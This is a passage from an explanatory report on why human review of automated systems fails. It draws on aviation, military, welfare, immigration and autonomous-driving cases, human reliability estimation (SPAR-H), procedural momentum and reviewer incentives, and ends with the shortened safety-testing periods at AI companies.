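The flood explains why the alarm system was useless by the end, but not the previous five hours. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Liquid was therefore building up behind a valve that the operators had reason to believe was open. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but they would still have been relying on a false reading. HSE adds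 that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On each, a faulty sensor made a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switch. To end the cycle, they had to cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

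Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise the problem and use an existing emergency procedure. Federal guidance allowed the company to assume that they would respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out the cause from several symptoms, some of which pointed to different emergencies.

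The EDPS says pilots became distrustful of MCAS and hesitated or struggled to override it. Distrust is a poor explanation for the first crash, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the crew probably did not know it existed. The crew in the second crash knew about MCAS and cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that should have moved it instead. They had made the right decision but could not carry it out in the time available.

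The evening before the first crash, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, stopped the same aircraft's nose-down movements and landed safely. The NTSB argued that the Ethiopian investigation of the second crash paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Neither point justifies the four-second assumption, because it had to hold for ordinary crews facing every symptom of the fault at once.

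### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

In the first case, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew fired in self-defence. The British military inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not to identify false alarms, and some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

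The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real, so the crew had good reason to fire on weak evidence. They also had little independent information with which to question the classification. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to contact other units or keep watching the track.

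A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The second shooting shows that a human step in such a system may provide little control. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready in response to an apparent missile. The system was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough for it to fire. If that account is right, the officer was preparing for a decision on whether to fire, and the system fired before anyone made it.

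### Estimating the effect of combined conditions

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail at a task, usually to include human error in calculations of a plant's overall risk. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is one of the simpler methods. It starts with a basic error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button.

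The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. The manual, NUREG/CR-6883, gives these values for diagnosis, among others:

| Condition | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 |
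| Equipment design | Poor | 10 |
| Equipment design | Missing or misleading information | 50 |

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) defines available time relative to the time the task requires. If the two are equal, time is barely adequate. If the operator has less time than the task requires, as the surprised operator at the tank does, the method sets the probability of failure to 1, whatever the operator's skill.

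Take an operator who has barely enough time, is under high stress and is tired. The composite multiplier, C, is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. Multiplying the basic probability, p, by 100 gives 1, or certain failure, and one more adverse condition would give an impossible probability above 1. SPAR-H therefore uses a correction when three or more conditions are adverse:

P(error) = pC ÷ [p(C − 1) + 1]

= (0.01 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) ≈ 0.50

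The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, so the operator is about as likely to misdiagnose the problem as to get it right.

The formula can also help identify which condition to improve first. With the correction applied throughout, adequate time would reduce the error probability from 50% to 9%, rest would reduce it to 17%, and removing the high stress would reduce it to 34%. Training this operator to stay calm would therefore address the least influential of the three conditions.

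Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against counting the same problem twice, because stress often comes from a shortage of time, which already has its own multiplier. They also advise against rating ordinary anxiety as high stress, since a little stress can improve performance and it does harm mainly when events differ from what operators have trained for.

Other safety engineers are less optimistic. HSE's *Control systems* says designers typically assume a 10% chance that an operator will fail to take the correct action when needed, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim a figure as low as 1%, but no lower. A company whose final safeguard is a human operator would therefore need strong evidence to claim that the operator will almost never fail.

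### How far to trust the estimates

The multipliers look more precise than the evidence behind them justifies. Boring and Blackman traced the multipliers' history in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, published two years after the manual. Many came from an older method, THERP, whose figures rest partly on expert judgement. Where THERP and other sources gave no suitable figure, SPAR-H's developers used expert judgement to extrapolate one.

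The multiplier for barely adequate time shows how much such choices matter. THERP's table puts the chance of a failed diagnosis at 1% when operators have 30 minutes after an alarm, 10% when they have 20 and 50% when they have 10. SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 matches the increase from the 30-minute figure to the 20-minute one. Using the 10-minute figure instead would give a multiplier of 50 and raise the tired, stressed operator's error probability from 50% to 83%.

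The ratings are also coarse. Fatigue from one long day has the same multiplier as fatigue from 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts, unless the analyst judges the operator completely unfit. The correction rule can also cancel out the effect of extra stress. Barely adequate time and fatigue are only two adverse conditions, so the plain product applies and gives an error probability of 50%. Adding high stress triggers the correction, and the result is still 50%.

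Multiplying also assumes that each condition has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. But a tired operator may be able to check their work twice if they have plenty of time and not if they are in a hurry, which a fixed multiplier for fatigue cannot reflect. In one experiment with a simplified computer simulation of a plant, the effect of task complexity depended on how much time and experience people had. Their error rates were also higher than SPAR-H predicted.

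The largest tests compared predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews. In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014), teams of analysts using various methods, including SPAR-H, predicted how 14 crews would handle emergencies in a Norwegian simulator. Estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and analysts tended to underestimate the chance of failure in the hardest situations. In a follow-up at a US plant, nine teams predicted the performance of four crews, and teams using the same method also reached different answers, largely because they understood the task and its difficulties differently.

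Even these studies could not measure small error probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 19%. The tests are therefore better for checking whether analysts identify the difficult tasks than whether an estimated error probability such as 0.01 is correct.

The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce differences between analysts. It also models uncertainty about time, which a single rating such as "barely adequate" leaves out. Crews, like drivers, differ in how long they need, so time that is barely adequate for an average crew will be too short for many others.

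## Procedural momentum: why stopping is harder than continuing

At Milford Haven, staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. People also carry on for too long when there is no emergency. A clerk with a quiet afternoon and a complete file may approve a doubtful decision because approving it takes one click and stopping it takes a written explanation. That difference in effort creates procedural momentum.

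### How a procedure gains momentum

Some systems carry out their proposals unless a person objects in time. If the reviewer is off sick or undecided, the proposal goes ahead just as if they had read the file and agreed. An organisation can instead require approval before the system acts, but approving may still be easier than objecting.

It is easier when only objections need reasons. Writing them takes time and leaves a document that a supervisor can criticise later. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, K the cost to the reviewer of letting a wrong output through, D the cost to them of stopping a sound one, and s the extra work of justifying an objection. Objecting is worthwhile for the reviewer only when

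p > (D + s) ÷ (K + D)

Suppose a reviewer who misses an error later spends 45 minutes correcting it, and one who objects needlessly loses 5 minutes. If objections need no reasons, the reviewer saves time on average by objecting whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. Requiring a 20-minute justification for each objection raises that threshold to 50%, so a reviewer trying to save time will approve an output that they think has a 40% chance of being wrong. Requiring the same justification for approvals would bring the threshold back to 10%, but would add 20 minutes to every case.

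Earlier approvals add momentum when later reviewers treat them as evidence that an output is correct, and sometimes they are evidence. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and a first reviewer stops 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. About 4.5% of the outputs that reach the second reviewer are then wrong. If the first reviewer signs everything unread, 10% are still wrong, and the second reviewer cannot tell from the signatures which kind of review took place.

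Relying on a colleague can cancel the benefit of having two reviewers. Two people who each independently catch 60% of errors catch 84% between them. If each counts on the other and their detection rates fall to 30%, they catch 51% between them, less than the 60% one careful reviewer would catch alone. The EDPS describes an alternative in which two people assess the same case in parallel without seeing each other's decisions, so that neither influences the other.

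Work already done and steps already scheduled also discourage people from stopping, but only the scheduled steps are a good reason to continue. A reviewer cannot recover the three weeks spent preparing a case, whatever they decide, but cancelling tomorrow's hearing would cause disruption that continuing would avoid. This disruption usually grows as a process advances, so objecting early causes the least. That may be one reason why users of Claude Code reject its plans far more often than its individual commands.

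### How momentum differs from automation bias

Automation bias and procedural momentum can lead reviewers to approve the same case for different reasons. A reviewer with automation bias follows the machine instead of checking, and so underestimates p. A reviewer affected by momentum may have checked the case and estimated p correctly, but needs more doubt than before to make objecting worthwhile. In the example above, someone who puts the risk at 2% only because the software is usually right shows automation bias, while someone who puts it at 40% and approves anyway is avoiding the 20-minute justification.

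An organisation could ask reviewers to record, privately and before deciding, how likely they think an error is. This could distinguish reviewers who trust the software too much from those who doubt its output but do not object. Better evidence may help the first group, but the second needs an easier way to object.

### Pilots who keep to the plan

Aviation researchers use the term plan continuation bias for the tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have changed. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined cases from a set of 37 accidents in which the NTSB had found that the crew's behaviour was a cause. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of the accidents. The crew had commonly continued with the original plan, such as a landing, when conditions favoured a different course. According to *Continuation Bias*, an aviation safety article, almost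 75% of tactical decision errors involved continuing with the original plan.

Orasanu and Martin suggest that crews continued because the warning signs were ambiguous, their goals conflicted, or the crews underestimated the risk or did not think through the consequences. Ambiguity is especially important to momentum because a crew must justify the disruption of diverting to another airport, and unclear signs are a poor justification. If the weather worsens gradually, there may never be an obvious moment to change course. Earlier flights that ended safely in similar conditions can also make the risk seem smaller than it is.

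A Flight Safety Foundation article on 19 airline accidents found plan continuation bias among the most common themes. But accident reports leave out the crews who continued and landed safely. If crews continue in 90% of comparable situations, and continuing is no more dangerous than changing the plan, about 90% of accidents will follow a decision to continue.

In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) avoided this problem by studying ordinary flights. They combined weather and flight-tracking data from about 63 hours of storms around Dallas–Fort Worth in 1997. Arriving aircraft flew through storm cells 1,310 times and around them 642 times. Controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid rain of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale. Most crews avoided such rain when they were far from the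 airport, but most flew through it when they were close.

| Storms encountered | Condition | Share flown through | Comparison | Share flown through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher | Within 25 km of the airport | 90% | Farther away | 26% |
| Level 3 or higher | Another aircraft used the route in the previous 10 minutes | 56% | No aircraft had | 26% |
| Level 3 or higher, more than 25 km out | Over 15 minutes behind schedule | 39% | Not that late | 18% |
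| Any level, with frequent lightning | Night | 69% | Day | 40% |

The sizes of these differences are approximate because some of the study's counts are inconsistent. For example, the study reports figures of 51% and 15% for late aircraft at all distances, but the counts behind them are incompatible with its total for heavy storms. The comparisons also include only 36 encounters for late flights and 42 for night flights.

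The behaviour in the second row resembles a reviewer relying on an earlier sign-off. Part of the difference arises because aircraft following others met more of their storms near the airport, where most crews flew through them. But even within 25 km of the airport, over 90% of followers flew through heavy storms, compared with 43% of aircraft with nobody recently ahead of them. Following can be reasonable, since another aircraft's safe passage is evidence that the route is usable. But Rhoda and Pawlak warn that wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, can build up in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

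Stopping also had greater drawbacks near the airport, where aircraft that went around storms flew much longer routes. In their conference summary, *The Thunderstorm Penetration/Deviation Decision in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak call flying through the storms "quite possibly a rational choice" given the crews' estimates of the drawbacks. Crews close to landing are also busier, have less room to turn and get a less clear picture from their radar. The researchers did not interview the pilots, so they couldn't tell which of these factors mattered. The study shows when crews are more likely to continue, but not how often continuing was the wrong decision.

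It also shows that stopping too late can be dangerous. On several occasions, storms filled the usual routes for abandoning a landing before the airport stopped using its runways. After the first crew abandoned its approach, several aircraft turned sharply into very heavy rain, wind shear and microbursts (violent downdraughts). An organisation that gives its operators a stop button should therefore check whether stopping is still safe late in the process.

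### Poland's job-seeker profiles

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three categories. It scored each person on 24 questions. Existing records supplied eight of the answers, and counsellors filled in the rest during an interview. About a third of job seekers fell into the lowest category, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they had no right to appeal.

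Counsellors could accept the software's category without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. According to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska), counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Nearly half of the counsellors had used the option at least once, so many evidently knew how to override the software but seldom did.

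They also had very little time. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and the average interview that December took 5.2 minutes. Spending three minutes writing a justification would have increased the time for such a case by more than half. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions if someone later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

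Automation bias is a poor explanation for the low override rate, because many staff distrusted the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and worked around it instead.

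Some staff worked around the score by influencing the answers that went into it. A question about obstacles to work offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for someone whose main problem was having no registered address, but chose poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills if the problem was personal hygiene. Some staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the lowest category whatever their automatic score. Staff therefore had more influence than the 0.58% figure indicates, but much of it left no record that a job seeker or auditor could challenge.

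The Polish case is good evidence that people can disagree with a system and still leave its decisions in place. It doesn't show how much the written justification contributed, because the same counsellors also had heavy caseloads and feared repercussions. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on their oversight. It is also unclear how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong. After a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court in 2018, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

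### VioGén and the Home Office tool

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, cited by the EDPS, found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers therefore departed from the system nearly nine times as often as Polish counsellors did, but they didn't necessarily check its output more carefully, because the two systems may have made errors at very different rates.

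The 95% figure is also weak evidence of momentum. Officers may have agreed with a good assessment, trusted a poor one, or doubted the assessment but let it stand. To tell these apart, an auditor would need to know what officers had to do to change a score, whether they had private doubts, and what later happened in the cases they left unchanged.

The UK Home Office uses software called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend immigration enforcement actions. There is more evidence about the procedure officials follow than about the decisions they make. Drawing on documents the Home Office disclosed, the campaign group Privacy International reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. EIN, an immigration information service, quotes a *Guardian* report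 that officials must also tick boxes giving their reasons for a rejection.

The Home Office says IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. It told the data protection regulator, the ICO, that staff consider each recommendation, can accept or reject it, and have no targets for how many they accept. These statements are compatible with Privacy International's account, because rejecting a recommendation can take more work than accepting it even without a target.

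Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about automated tools that make recommendations in UK immigration operations (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. In those cases, an inspector reading the file could not tell whether the official had considered the recommendation or accepted it automatically. The procedure makes accepting easier than rejecting, but only data on officials' decisions could show how often they accept recommendations they doubt.

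### A process that is nearly always right

Procedural momentum is hardest to identify when a system rarely makes mistakes. For example, a council's software might handle 1,000 renewals of disabled parking permits a week and get two wrong, while a clerk has approved every renewal for a year. Spending ten minutes on each file would take about 167 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time staff, to find at most two errors.

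The clerk may have good reason to approve these renewals unread, even if approving takes one click and objecting takes a form. A procedure can therefore have momentum without causing harm, but it becomes dangerous when conditions change. If a software update raised the error rate to 15%, a clerk who had good reason to approve files unread would want to stop, while one who was only avoiding the form might not. Their records from before the update would look identical, and neither clerk would notice the higher error rate without reading some files.

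Checking a random sample of approvals would show whether the system is still accurate. Even if 300 checks found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, so the council would need a larger sample to confirm a rate of two in 1,000. It could also place test cases with known errors among the real ones. But a clerk who does not flag one may not have read it, so the council would also need to ask whether the clerk noticed the error.

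The council could test momentum more directly by making objecting a one-click choice in a randomly chosen half of cases and asking independent experts to check the objections. Suppose 1,000 cases under the old rule produced 6 objections and 1,000 under the new rule produced 40. If about 20 of the 34 additional objections were correct, the old rule had been letting real errors through, but if only one was correct, it had mainly been preventing needless interruptions.

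### The case for letting a process continue

Requiring approval before decisions take effect delays the correct ones as well as the wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a heating grant, the software gets 20 decisions wrong, and review adds ten days to every application. If reviewers catch 12 of the errors, the 980 people with correct decisions wait a total of 9,800 extra days, or about 800 days for every error caught. That may be too much delay to justify preventing small overpayments that the council can recover.

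The same calculation can support stopping by default when an error would do serious or lasting harm. Paying a grant while checks continue helps the applicant, whereas Cigna's process moved towards refusing payment and the Home Office tool recommends enforcement action. An organisation that lets a process run by default should consider who a mistake would harm and whether it could still be corrected.

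Requiring reasons for an override can also protect people from arbitrary decisions. Poland's ministry wanted more consistent treatment across job centres, but its training material allowed staff to change a category when they sensed that a person's attitude didn't match their answers. A written reason makes it easier to challenge a counsellor who acts on prejudice. But accepting a score can also do harm. If staff had to give a brief reason for either choice, job seekers would have something to challenge, and accepting the score would not be the quicker option.

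## Targets, pay and blame: how organisations shape review

Even a reviewer who can object with one click may hold back if managers dislike overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres. The results employers reward and the mistakes they punish also influence whether reviewers look for errors at all.

### When checking is worth the effort

A simple model treats checking as a choice. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, g the amount by which checking raises the detection rate, R the reviewer's reward for each error caught, and C the cost of the effort. Checking pays when

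p × g × R > C

Suppose checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at €1 and raises the chance of detecting an error from zero to 50%. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer must earn more than €20 per error caught for checking to be worthwhile. If 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer must earn more than €2,000 per error, because catching one takes 2,000 checks on average.

The employer's total bill need not rise, since paying €2,000 once every 2,000 checks still averages €1 per check. It does rise if the employer sees only whether the final result is correct, and cannot tell a caught error from an output that was right from the start. The employer then has to pay a bonus for every correct result. Because checking makes a correct result only slightly more likely, the bonus must be as large as the reward for a caught error, and the employer must pay it in nearly every case.

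| Outputs that are wrong | Reward or bonus needed | Average cost per case, paying per caught error | Average cost per case, paying per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €1 | €19 |
| 1% | €200 | €1 | €199 |
| 0.1% | €2,000 | €1 | €1,999 |

Vigilance becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may respond by delaying a better system, running it without human review or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The problem is easier to solve when failures are predictable. If the 10 errors in 1,000 outputs all fall within a recognisable group of 50, reviewers need to check only those 50, and the reward needed for each catch drops from €200 to €10.

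More elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the error rate, p, falls towards zero. With a fixed bonus per correct result, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. With more complicated schemes, the proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. Seeded test cases avoid the problem because the employer decides how often those errors appear.

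A penalty would cost the employer much less than a bonus. Fining reviewers €2,000 for each missed error gives them the same reason to check, but it also punishes people who do the job properly. In this example, a careful reviewer still misses five of the 10 errors in 10,000 outputs and loses €10,000. Few employers fine their staff, but the threat of a reprimand or dismissal works in a similar way.

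As in the queueing model, reviewers also have less reason to check when other people deal with the errors they miss. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with it later takes 600. Checking saves time overall if more than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. If the reviewer does only a tenth of the later work, the same formula gives a threshold of 10%. Reviewers who considered only their own time would therefore not check a system that gets 5% of its outputs wrong, even though checking would cut the total time spent on review and errors from 30 minutes a case to about 14.

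### Do reviewers respond mainly to pay?

These models assume that reviewers weigh money and time against effort and care about little else. But the mammogram readers in England keep looking for cancer without a bonus for each case, even though they find it in fewer than 1% of the women they screen. Money may also make reviewers try harder without making them more accurate, as it did in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment.

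Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested how people's effort changes with the quality of an AI system. He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and judged whether the applicant's maths ability was above a set level. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice they knew to be right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. All earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and followed its advice more often.

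The recruiters' accuracy suffered little, if at all. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the results that they were right 72.3% of the time without advice, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two systems was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins points out that recruiters would have done better on this task by simply following the better system, which would have made them right about 85% of the time.

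The experiment supports the prediction that people try less hard as AI improves. It can't show how much pay matters, because every group could earn the same bonus. Recruiters also read in their instructions that the better system had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", and such wording may affect effort as much as the accuracy figures do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a related possibility, in which workers misjudge how capable the AI is and adjust their effort accordingly.

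Telling people they are accountable is cheaper than paying them, but its effects are inconsistent. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

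That research concerned cockpit automation. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea with people who used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more, but warning them that the system could make mistakes did. In the incentive model, such a warning raises the reviewer's estimate of p, and an employer can give it without threatening anyone.

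Reviewers may also care more about their employer's goals than about the people affected. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviewees were volunteers from the experiment, so their answers suggest a motive but do not show how common it was. A bonus for catching errors would help little if reviewers do not regard an unfair recommendation as an error.

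### Targets for speed and agreement

Error counts can mislead managers. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions see only the errors their reviewers catch. Suppose the software makes 100 errors a month. If the reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, recorded errors fall from 80 to 20, and a manager could conclude that the software has improved.

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined faulty automation with pressure on the staff who handled its results. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records to find people it had overpaid. When it lacked details of someone's fortnightly pay, it spread their annual income evenly across the year. A person who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those without work. Staff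 had previously investigated mismatches, often by asking employers for records, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debts themselves.

The Royal Commission that reported on Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2023 called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. Staff described pressure to meet performance targets for completing reviews. The targets discouraged them from spending an hour finding out what someone had really earned, though they did not cause the faulty calculation. Dropping the targets would have helped only if staff could also reject a debt based on averaged income.

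Some targets reward staff for agreeing with the software. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth expected staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length forecast by an algorithm called nH Predict. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, a case manager who allowed one patient extra days might have had to end another's care early to meet it.

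Cigna's scorecard measured speed, so a doctor could in principle have met it by objecting quickly, but a target for agreement counts against reviewers whenever they disagree with the forecast, even if they do so quickly and for good reasons.

UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care patients may need and does not make coverage decisions, which the company says follow Medicare's criteria. Patients' families have brought a proposed class action against the company. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead. The judge did not decide whether the allegations about the algorithm are true.

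### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and cameras.

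| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
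| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car gradually | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not detect that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

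Uber had added the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If the strongest braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the braking system's radar could interfere with the test system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfectly working sensors, the factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

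The design therefore relied on the operator to notice the danger without help. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That left little margin, since drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. But Uber's rules required operators to watch the road and keep a foot above the brake, which should have made them faster than many of those drivers.

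The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue and attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

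Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to record events, and no longer had a colleague who might notice their attention drifting.

Uber banned phone use and had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, and Uber had removed the second operator, who was best placed to report one. The penalty for using a phone was severe, but operators working alone had little reason to expect it. Investigators found no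 evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, and attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

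### Who takes the blame

In 2019, prosecutors said they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she was checking work messages while the show played. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the company and its technology by absorbing the blame.

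The Tempe case only partly fits this description. The operator had no control over the delayed braking or the decision to have her work alone, and she was the only person convicted. But she had training, working brakes and a clear rule against using a phone. Unlike the surprised operator at the overflowing tank, she had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. Other road users depended on her to watch the road, and a rule gives them little protection if the person who breaks it never faces consequences.

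However, Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, and this had not stopped the problem. Only the company could bring back the second operator, keep the emergency braking switched on and check operators' attention as they drove, and it did all three after the crash. The operator can therefore be responsible for her lapse while Uber is responsible for conditions that made it more likely and its consequences worse.

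*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* treats this as a problem of dividing liability. In its model, the manufacturer decides how accurate to make an AI system, and the user decides how much effort to put into a decision. Manufacturers have less reason to improve accuracy if users bear all the liability, and users have less reason to check if manufacturers bear it all. Where the user is an employee, the employer needs to bear some of it too, because it decides how many people do the checking and how much time they get.

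Fear of blame may also make reviewers more reluctant to object, which legal protection for staff who override could ease.

### Release deadlines in AI companies

AI companies also rely on human reviewers when they test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. A fixed launch date limits the testers' time and makes it expensive for the company to act on anything they find late.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models, compared with several months in the past. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

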